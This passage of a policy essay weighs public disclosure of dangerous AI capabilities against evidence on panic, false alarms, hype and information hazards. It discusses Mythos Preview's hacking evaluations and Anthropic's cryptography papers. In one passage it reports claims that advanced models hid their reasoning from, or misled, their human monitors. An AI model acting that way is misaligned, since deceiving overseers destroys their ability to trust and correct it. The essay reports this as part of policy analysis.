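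The board succeeded partly because some of its questions were not purely technical. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) argues that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments when they do research for use in policy, and that those judgments should reflect the public's values.

By that reasoning, citizens should have a say in how OpenAI treats a model when the company "cannot rule out" that the model has a dangerous ability. The right policy depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

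However, the board's members had four months, expert help and access to documents. Their success doesn't show that a newspaper reader could judge an AI model from a one-sentence notice, although the notice could prompt legislators to set up a similar panel. The hearings were also less open than they looked. Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

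A city's power to refuse also ends at its boundary. When the biotechnology company Biogen was considering Cambridge, one of its executives told The Harvard Crimson (1980), "If the city does not want us, we will go elsewhere." Biogen still opened there in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the established rules were part of the attraction. He is not a neutral judge, and the two universities would probably have drawn companies anyway. An AI company can rent computing power almost anywhere, so a comparable right of refusal would need the backing of a national government or an international agreement.

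### More people to find mistakes

The Cambridge board mostly weighed other people's evidence. Finding a mistake in the evidence takes more specialised skill, and the argument from scrutiny is about how to get more of it:

1. A company's argument that its model is safe may contain mistakes that its own staff miss.
2. More reviewers, with different backgrounds, will find more of the mistakes.
3. Outsiders can review only what they know about.
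4. Therefore companies should publish.

Suppose five employees review a safety case that contains a serious flaw, and each has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Suppose 300 outsiders read it too, and each has only a 1% chance because they know less. The chance that at least one reader notices the flaw rises to about 97% (1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.99³⁰⁰).

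This answers part of the objection that the public lacks the knowledge to judge. Most citizens would never find the flaw, but only one person has to, and nobody can be sure beforehand who will. The real benefit would be smaller than in the example, because readers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If the company had redacted the passage containing the flaw, the chance would remain 41% however many outsiders read the rest. Outsiders would also raise many mistaken objections, which the company would have to sort through.

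The argument supports publishing safety cases much more than it supports bare notices. If a company announces only that a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders have no reasoning to check, though they at least learn that there is a safety case worth asking for.

### Power that nobody granted

The argument from power does not depend on whether the model is safe:

1. A sufficiently capable AI gives whoever controls it a large advantage over everyone else.
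2. If only a company and a few officials know about it, nobody else can object or prepare.
3. In a democracy, nobody should hold great power that citizens have not granted and cannot check.
4. Therefore the public must know.

Writing in Time, Ball and Kokotajlo called such an imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". The argument needs some limit, because companies lawfully keep many advantages that no voter approved, such as secret recipes and manufacturing methods. It applies to capabilities that could put their owner beyond the reach of competitors or the law, which might include breaking into most of the country's computer networks but would not include writing better advertisements.

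Citizens who learn that a company could break into their computers still can't stop it from doing so. The reply is that other people already have some power over the company, but can use it only if they know when to. Courts can issue orders, legislators can hold hearings, large customers can cancel contracts and employees can refuse to work on a project. Disclosure helps if these people respond to it, and studies of pollution reporting give some idea of how often they do.

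### What happened when factories had to report

In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. Soon afterwards, a pesticide release in West Virginia sent 150 people to hospital. Partly in response, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act required manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees to report their yearly releases of any listed chemical they used above a set amount. The list initially had about 300 chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which set no limits on releases.

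Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the inventory. Bui (2005) was more doubtful in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. Nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so nobody knows whether they were already falling. The public also had no way to verify the companies' figures. Bui studied oil refineries and found that their releases had really fallen and that they had not simply switched to unlisted chemicals. But much of the improvement seemed to be a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants.

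Some studies found that heavily polluting companies lost stock market value when the EPA released its data, which would give managers a reason to clean up. Bui pointed out that these studies treated the companies' share prices as independent of one another, even though every company's figures came out on the same day. When she corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer significant. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) later found that investors' reactions varied among three highly polluting industries, so her result for oil may not hold in other industries.

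Part of the reported decline may not have happened. A plant that cut its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could fall below the reporting threshold and disappear from the inventory while releasing almost as much as before. Lori Snyder, in the EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), used more detailed records from Massachusetts to estimate this error. At worst, it accounted for about 40% of the reported decline there. If the same were true nationally, a reported fall of 45% would be a real fall of 27%.

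Bui (2012), in *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior*, added that the inventory covered less than 1% of the chemicals registered with the EPA. The trend also looked quite different if researchers weighted chemicals by toxicity instead of counting pounds.

The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than the headline figure. Bui thought it had worked mainly through state and local governments, which used the data to write tougher rules. In the same EPA volume, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan compared trends at 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. The ratio of plants that cut their releases to plants that increased them was higher in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Those states may differ in other ways, but it makes sense that data would have more effect where organised groups were ready to use it.

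In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of transparency policies in many fields, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure changes behaviour when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when the organisation that disclosed it notices their reaction and has a reason to respond. In Los Angeles, for example, diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade on the door as they choose where to eat, and a restaurant with a bad grade soon loses customers.

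A notice about an unreleased AI model fits this pattern badly for most people, who make no regular decisions that it could inform and can't boycott a model that isn't on sale. It fits better for a company choosing an AI supplier, a security team planning its work or a legislator deciding how to vote on a bill. Experience with the inventory also suggests that companies might keep a model's official score just below a threshold, as factories could with their chemicals. But there are only a handful of frontier developers to watch, compared with the 21,000 plants that reported in 1999.

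Bui also describes a study of the chemical industry which found that investors might not react to a single announcement, but did react once several years of reports let them compare a company's performance over time. Her criticism of the stock market studies applies to this one too. If the finding is right, it favours regular reports on AI capabilities over occasional notices.

### What Americans tell pollsters

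Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they support disclosure by AI companies. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults at its own expense, asking whether they would support requiring companies "to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on "their most powerful AI systems". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% were in favour, 55% of them strongly, and 11% were opposed, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The same share wanted independent review before deployment. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports almost equal support for disclosure among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%).

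The 89% figure warrants caution. Verasight's published results for the question have no "don't know" category. When Verasight asked the same people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The disclosure question also mentioned no disadvantages. In the same survey, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, so respondents may have been willing to endorse most measures against these companies.

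In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred speed. In a survey of 2,000 adults, Caridi-Doyle of the RAND Corporation also found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems. People therefore seem to support oversight even when a survey mentions a disadvantage, though neither survey was about public disclosure.

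The polls are less clear about whether companies should tell the public or only the government. In Verasight's survey, 49% thought the government should have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 16% preferred the company. That might favour briefing the government confidentially, but the people CBS News surveyed had little faith in the government's AI policy. AIPI (2026) asked in June about letting government experts test the most advanced models before release, which would inform officials but not necessarily the public.

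None of these questions was about a model that a company uses only internally. A pollster could ask people whether they would want to be told that such a model had become dangerous, even if the announcement might also help a rival or a criminal. The answers would be better evidence of support for public notice than the 89% figure is.

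## Panic, false alarms and hype

Nearly nine in ten Americans told Verasight that AI companies should have to disclose their safety test results, but we can't infer from that how people would react to a particular disclosure. They might overreact, or they might ignore it because earlier warnings hadn't come true or because they thought it was advertising.

### How people behave in disasters

In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) found that researchers mostly use the word "panic" in one of two ways. Some mean extreme and groundless fear. Others mean flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) starts from a dictionary definition that combines the two: excessive fear that leads people to act recklessly to reach safety. Alarm can be reasonable, as when a senator reads about a dangerous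 model and demands a hearing. A family that responds by emptying its bank account and driving to the mountains the same afternoon has probably panicked.

Panic in this sense seems to be rare. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only a few marginal cases. The well-studied 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Most of the roughly 1,200 people in the club's largest room lined up calmly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but they did not attack one another to get out. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

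A public notice resembles a news broadcast more than a fire, and Quarantelli describes two broadcasts that supposedly caused mass panic. In the United States, a radio drama presented a Martian invasion as news. Only 12% of its audience found the idea even remotely believable, and many of the stories about people fleeing came from sensational newspaper reports. Years later, a Swedish station broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic, but a survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled. These cases are better evidence of how few people believe an alarming broadcast than of how believers react.

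The research has other limits. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so he can't say how often people panic. The frequency also depends on how panic is defined, which is still disputed. *Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025) reviews the difficulties. If only reckless or selfish behaviour counts, for example, a terrified crowd that behaves well has not panicked.

### Officials who expect panic

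Leaders who expect panic may withhold information that people need. Clarke writes that during the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, power company representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. They said they were trying to reduce panic. Clarke also writes that the US Army promised it could destroy its chemical weapons without releasing any chemicals. Mustard gas and sarin escaped anyway, and researchers found that many people no longer trusted the Army's promises. Those people might not believe a warning about a more serious leak. If an AI company tried to keep people calm by hiding a capability, the public might not believe its later notices.

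*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Clarke and Chess drew on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, among other examples, and called their argument "evocative, not definitive". Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* quotes them acknowledging that the claim about elites is controversial.

If they are right, confidential briefings still carry a risk of overreaction, and the few officials who receive them can do a great deal of damage. A frightened president might seize a company's data centres or order an attack on another country's, whereas a citizen might move her savings. But officials may also be better informed than the public and have advisers to restrain them, so it's hard to say which audience is more likely to overreact.

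### Where the comparison with AI is weak

According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, panic usually occurs only when people believe that they are about to be trapped in a confined space and that the ways out are closing, when flight seems the only way to survive, and when nobody is available to help. A notice about an unreleased model would hardly ever create these conditions, because there would be no obvious place to flee from or to.

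The comparison is much less reassuring about money. Quarantelli's review deliberately leaves out financial panics, which economists study separately. In a bank run, a depositor may reasonably believe her bank is sound and still withdraw her money because she expects others to withdraw theirs. She doesn't have to be hysterical or selfish, and she can do it on her phone. A notice that a model could break into banks' computer systems might therefore start a run even if most people reacted sensibly. Deposit insurance makes this less likely, and giving banking regulators a few hours' warning would let them prepare answers to the obvious questions.

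Disasters also tend to bring people together because victims can see who needs help. After a notice about AI, people might worry for months without being able to help anyone or find out whether the danger had passed. Research on fires and earthquakes provides little evidence about that kind of fear.

### Banks and regulators after the Mythos notice

In April 2026, Anthropic's notice about Mythos Preview caused more visible alarm among bank executives and regulators than among bank customers, and no bank run followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the model's hacking ability. British financial regulators also discussed the risk. Anthropic gave JPMorgan Chase and several large technology companies access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers did.

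This alarm was useful because Anthropic had described a specific ability, finding and exploiting software flaws. The banks could respond by looking for such flaws and speeding up their security updates. Regulators would have had much less to discuss if Anthropic had announced only that its new model was dangerous.

Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell around the same time. Investors may have expected AI to do some of the work those companies sell. Some may have feared a wave of attacks, though that would presumably have increased demand for security products. Software shares had already been falling that year over worries about competition from AI, so the notice was probably not the only cause.

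### Politicians after the November report

On November 24, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' unreleased models could not be released safely. Mills also reported, citing her sources, that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled their human monitors about it. The same day, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) described the reaction as horror.

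Reporters collected reactions mostly from politicians and commentators. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes an AI commentator's remark that "the cognitive nuclear bomb is nigh" and an activist's advice to "pull the plug". It also reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. That was a sensible response to a report with anonymous sources and claims that outsiders couldn't check.

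*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the measures senators asked for the next day. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz objected to waiting until the following year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to act. Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Asking Congress to pass a law is an ordinary political response to a perceived danger, though people who think a pause would be disastrous may consider Sanders's proposal an overreaction.

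It's also hard to tell how much the report changed anyone's mind. Schatz had already co-sponsored the Senate's transparency bill in September. The Business Times attributed the better prospects for safety legislation to large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern about AI. The report gave these politicians a new reason to speak and probably made their demands more urgent. But no survey measured how the public reacted, and the Swedish broadcast is a good reason not to infer the reaction from headlines.

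### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 for the first time on the day the report appeared. They had been trading for less than a week.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 | First day of trading |
| November 20 | Fell by about 9% | The chief executive and president sold shares to the underwriters |
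| November 23 | Fell by 1.4% | Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, and AI shares rallied |
| November 24 | Fell by 6.6% | Axios published its report, and AI shares fell |
| November 30 | Rose by more than 10% during trading | Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next models |

The figure for November 20 follows from the reported prices and percentages for the surrounding days. It means the shares fell further on the Friday before the report than on the Tuesday it appeared.

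The report came out early enough to have affected the share price. Axios published it at 5:45 a.m. in New York, almost four hours before regular trading began, and the shares opened about 5% below Monday's close. They finished the day down much more than the Nasdaq Composite, which lost 1.4% according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). But finanzen.at attributed the fall to a wider sell-off in AI shares.

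The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* does not mention the Axios report. It cites high valuations, expensive data centres, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper models. It also reports that a filing late on Monday disclosed the two executives' sales, worth more than $280 million each. That disclosure is another possible reason for Tuesday's fall. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* mentions public scrutiny over AI safety, but only as background.

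To isolate the report's effect, an economist would normally estimate how a company's shares move with the rest of the market, then check whether they moved unusually on the day of the report. Anthropic's shares had traded for only three days before then, and all three were unusual. The later rise is also hard to interpret. Investors who had sold because they feared that safety problems would delay new models would have had little reason to buy when Amodei announced a delay, but the shares may have been recovering from the previous week.

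Even if the report caused the entire 6.6% fall, that wouldn't show that investors panicked. A company that can't safely release its best models may earn less from them, so its shares should be worth somewhat less.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Tornado warnings are useful for studying the effect of false alarms because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records what follows. About three quarters are false, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period.

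Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher proportion of warnings had been false, even after allowing for factors such as the strength of the tornadoes and how far ahead the warnings came. But casualty figures don't show whether the victims had ignored the warnings.

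In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a tornado event what they had actually done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties with higher false alarm rates. In the main statistical model, a rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking action by about 18%. If 70% of people would act in one county, about 66% would act in an otherwise identical county with the higher rate. Trainor and colleagues urged caution until others had confirmed the result.

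*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find the same effect. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with the official record of tornado warnings in each person's county. Neither the number of warnings nor the proportion that were false predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also notice more of the false ones.

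In both studies, people had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. Nearly 65% of Trainor and colleagues' respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. It's hard to see how a high rate of false alarms could make people complacent if they haven't noticed it. Some other difference between the counties may explain why people in some were less likely to act.

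Experiments can avoid that problem by assigning people to different forecasts. University of Washington psychologists did this with winter weather, and PreventionWeb describes their result as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues, reviewing the same experiment, note that lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance. Giving a probability seems to have mattered more. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included one.

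People also seem to forgive a false alarm if they understand the reason for it. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) says research on natural hazards generally suggests this. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise recommends openness, but warns that a high rate of false alarms can make warnings less effective over time.

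These findings suggest that one mistaken notice about an AI model would not make the public ignore the next, but they are less useful for predicting the effect of several. Someone who hears a tornado siren knows to go to the basement and can get there in a minute, while most people who read about a model's hacking ability have no such instructions. The notices would also come from only a few companies, whose motives people may trust less than a weather forecaster's.

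People can tell that a tornado warning was a false alarm if no tornado touches down, but they may not agree on which AI warnings were false. If a company correctly announces that its model can attack hospitals, then adds safeguards, and no hospital is attacked, some people will conclude that the company exaggerated. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Japan, is mildly encouraging because most respondents thought a flood warning was correct if the river reached a hazardous level, even if it did not overflow.

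Trainor and colleagues found less patience among Americans. About 35% defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause, and a few said that forecasters had lied. The Weather Service has no standard way to tell people that a warning was false or why. A company could do better by saying in its notice what result would show it was wrong, and publishing a correction if that result came in.

### Why a company might want its model to sound dangerous

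A warning about a model's abilities also advertises them. A model that can break into a well-defended network can probably also write good software, which customers will pay for. Investors may think the company is ahead of its rivals, talented engineers may want to work there, and officials may ask its executives for advice. Lawmakers might respond with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. A company may also find it convenient to call a model too dangerous to sell when it is really too expensive to run.

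Calling a model dangerous can also hurt its developer. Customers could look elsewhere, regulators could intervene, and courts could award larger damages if something went wrong. A notice is therefore more believable when the company gives up something valuable, such as a profitable release. Even then, the company may benefit from a warning that is true, so a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that it has exaggerated.

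### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing fluently for several paragraphs. OpenAI held back the full model because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam, and instead published a version about a twelfth of the size. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and complained that they could not check its claims without the full model.

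OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI made two claims about GPT-2, which people often cite as a false alarm. It was right about what the model could do, as anyone could tell from the samples of text. Its prediction that people would misuse the model did not obviously come true in the nine months before the full release. The danger may have been small, the delay may have helped, or propagandists may have found it easier to write their own propaganda. OpenAI also called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was unsure, but the headlines mostly left that out.

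The commercial motive was weaker than it would be today. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no product to sell, although it created a profit-making arm the next month and would soon need a lot of money. Sceptics still recall GPT-2 whenever a company says a model is too dangerous to release.

### The sceptics of Mythos Preview

Some people had similar doubts about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. The security company AISLE gave several small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of these flaws, and many of the models recognised them. AISLE suggested that this made Mythos less exceptional than it looked.

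But AISLE had done part of the work by choosing the code. It is much easier to find a flaw in a short extract than in a program with millions of lines. A fair comparison would give every model the whole program and count false reports as well as real flaws found. AISLE's result does show that the gap between Mythos and cheaper models was smaller for some parts of the task than for others.

Critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also pointed out that one of Anthropic's tests ran the Firefox browser's JavaScript software without its usual protective sandbox, so a working attack in that test would not by itself have taken over a user's computer. Others suspected that Anthropic restricted access because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. That may have been a factor, but a shortage of computing power would not make the model worse at hacking.

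The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

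These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the improvement. They don't show how dangerous Mythos was to a careful organisation, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute said it couldn't be sure that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

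Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models, as Anthropic had said, but the sceptics were right that some of the demonstrations had been easier than a real attack. Readers could work this out in April only because a competent outsider had access to the model.

### How much to believe an announcement

How much a notice should change people's minds depends on how often the company would issue the same notice if the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed it. They could picture 100 such models, of which 20 have crossed the threshold and 80 have not.

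Suppose 20 of 100 models have crossed a threshold. A candid company announces a crossing for 90% of those 20 and, by mistake, for 10% of the other 80, which makes 18 true announcements and 8 false ones. When people hear an announcement from this company, they should raise their estimate that the model has crossed the threshold from 20% to 18 ÷ 26, or 69%.

A promotional company announces a crossing in 95% of the cases where one has happened, but also in 50% of the cases where none has, because it wants the attention. It makes 19 true announcements and 40 false ones, so an announcement should raise people's estimate that a crossing has happened to only 19 ÷ 59, or 32%. People learn much less from its announcements than from the candid company's, even though it misses fewer real crossings.

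The public may not know which kind of company is making an announcement. If people consider the two kinds equally likely, the announcement should raise their estimate to about 44%. The candid company then loses much of its credibility because the other one exaggerates, so honest companies have a reason to support rules against exaggeration.

Three remedies could make a promotional company's announcements more believable. The figures in this table are invented to show how each would work.

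| Arrangement | Announcements when the model has crossed | Announcements when it has not | Estimate after an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Fixed wording | 95% | 20% | 54% |
| Penalties for false claims | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Outside test that confirms the claim | 86% | 5% | 81% |

Fixed wording would stop a company from hinting at a crossing with phrases such as "our most powerful model yet". The company would have to choose from a short list of statements, such as that it has confirmed the capability, thinks it more likely than not, or can't rule it out. The weather experiment suggests adding a probability. Readers could then check over several years whether about 70% of a company's "70% likely" findings turned out to be true. But a company could still lie in the approved language, so fixed wording mainly reduces vagueness.

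Penalties would discourage deliberate lies, but a company that faced them only for false announcements would keep quiet in some doubtful cases, so the table assumes that it announces only 80% of real crossings. Silence would then be less reassuring, because on these figures the chance that a silent company's model had crossed the threshold would rise from about 2% to 5%. To avoid this, a law would have to penalise concealment as well, and exempt honest mistakes from both penalties.

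An outside test has the largest effect in the example. The table assumes that the tester confirms 90% of true announcements and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. If the tester does not confirm the announcement, people should lower their estimate to about 5%, below the 20% they started with. This holds only if the tester makes its own measurements. If it only reads the company's results and agrees with them, the estimate stays at 32%.

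Outside testing would also give regulators the evidence they need to punish false claims. Because testing takes time, a company could publish its own finding first, along with the tester's name and the date results are expected.

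## Information hazards and competition between developers

A notice can do harm even if it is true and people believe it, because criminals, foreign governments and rival developers can read it too. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways in which spreading true information can cause harm or help someone else cause it. Four of his categories matter for notices about AI models:

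- Data hazards come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- Idea hazards come from a general idea, even without the details.
- Attention hazards come from pointing people towards something they could already have found out.
- Competitiveness hazards come from information that strengthens a competitor.

### What the bare fact gives away

A notice might reveal that a capability exists, how the developer produced it, how to use it, or where a thief could find the model.

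Learning that a capability exists can help an attacker. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating something, such as a nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that others will try to copy it and succeed. How much this helps depends on the attacker's resources. A criminal gang that hears about an unreleased model's hacking ability can't afford to train a model like it. A government with its own AI developers could decide to spend more on them, though it has probably already drawn the same conclusion from watching public models improve every few months.

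Merely disclosing that a model has a dangerous capability can also draw attention to a neglected danger. Bostrom quotes the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, who wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. AI companies have warned about biological weapons for years, so a notice that a model had crossed a biological threshold would add little to what is already public, though naming an overlooked pathogen might add a lot. Companies can avoid this by describing a capability in the same general terms as the published threshold.

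A notice doesn't have to explain how the developer produced the capability, and Ball and Kokotajlo would have let companies leave this out. But rivals who know when training ended and roughly how much computing power the company had can still estimate how much of the improvement came from a better method. This is mainly a competitiveness hazard, and some companies accept it. OpenAI, for example, published internal perplexity figures in November despite what rivals could learn from them.

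Knowing that a model has crossed a capability threshold does not help anyone use the capability. The danger arises when a company tries to prove its claim, because the most convincing evidence that a model can hack is a working attack. OpenAI dealt with this in September by publishing Astra's test scores and reporting the new flaws to the people who could fix them.

If a notice names the developer, thieves learn which company has the model. A gang that can make only one serious attempt on one of five companies has a 20% chance of picking the right one at random, and the notice raises that to 100%. An intelligence service that is already trying to get into all five gains almost nothing from the notice. In either case, the company can reduce the danger by strengthening its protection of the weights before it gives the notice.

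Keeping quiet also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. Something similar happened in November 2026, when Anthropic had a result about encryption that it was not ready to publish.

### Anthropic's encryption papers

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built, could solve some of the problems in use today, so organisations are moving to "post-quantum" methods. Two of the American standards for these methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions, and a structured lattice has an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

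On November 30, Anthropic announced on X that unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind both standards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) includes the full post. In theory, the algorithm is faster than earlier methods for keys much larger than anyone uses, but it is far slower for keys of realistic size. Anthropic had tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat. It said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

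Anthropic published these four papers in full, with proofs, so that others could test the work. It called them the "most impactful", which implies that there were more. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, reports that Anthropic had privately shared about 26 results. Some of the others may be in a public online collection from Anthropic. Anthropic's post did not name the models or say how much people had helped them, so the public learned more about the mathematics than about the capability.

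The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic shared its results with several of the panel's future members on November 16, two weeks before the public heard. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government, but the information does not seem to have reached everyone in Congress with an interest in the subject. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two House Democrats asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption only hours before the papers came out.

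The cryptographers agreed that the result was important in theory but harmless for now. CIRG called the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Bart Preneel, a former president of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, said in iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* that many more surprising breakthroughs would have to follow before the threat became real.

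Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, was more worried about the future. Before the papers appeared, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that if the result was correct, nobody could still assume these structured problems would be hard for quantum computers. He added that researchers often make impractical algorithms faster. CIRG also expected the attack to improve soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break.

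Publication therefore carried some risk, because attackers as well as defenders can build on the papers. But defenders need long advance warning. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to move the remaining systems. Agencies would want to know before they finish if the new method is ever going to become unsafe. CIRG recommended continuing the move, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also recommended making it easy to replace any one method later.

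### Two weeks of rumours

The delay gave specialists time to check the work and prepare a clear assessment for its release. According to Basis Desk, Anthropic had planned to publish on November 25, moved the date to November 27 because of Thanksgiving, and then to November 30. In the meantime, people outside the review began to suspect that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects the internet. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) mentions a speculative article in Nature on November 26 and a cryptic post that directed people to CIRG's new website. According to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell on the rumour.

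One advance reader, Charles Hoskinson, who works in cryptocurrency, also accidentally revealed the main paper's title. He posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a text but cannot turn back into the text. However, anyone could guess a title and check whether its hash matched, and Aaronson describes how someone found the right one by having AI models suggest plausible titles. Specialists could tell from the title which problems the paper attacked and roughly how fast. If Hoskinson had added a long random string to the title before calculating the hash, nobody could have tested their guesses.

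A company could use the same technique to establish the date of a finding. It would add a random string to its test report, publish the hash of the two together on the day it finished the tests, and release the report and the string later. Outsiders could then confirm that the company had not changed the report in between, though they would learn nothing from the hash before the release.

Several experts thought Anthropic had waited too long. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Murray saw little reason to keep a result secret for so long when it had no immediate implications for online security. Aaronson didn't understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had read a draft, had tried to calm people by posting that he did not think the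 result affected the major cryptocurrencies. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why this had been left to "random folks like me".

Knodel instead blamed the people who commented before they had the facts and wished everyone had waited. That is a lot to ask of people who hear that their bank's encryption may have failed. The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the panel, was pleased with the research itself. He told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption, because nothing else would make cryptographers trust it more (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026)).

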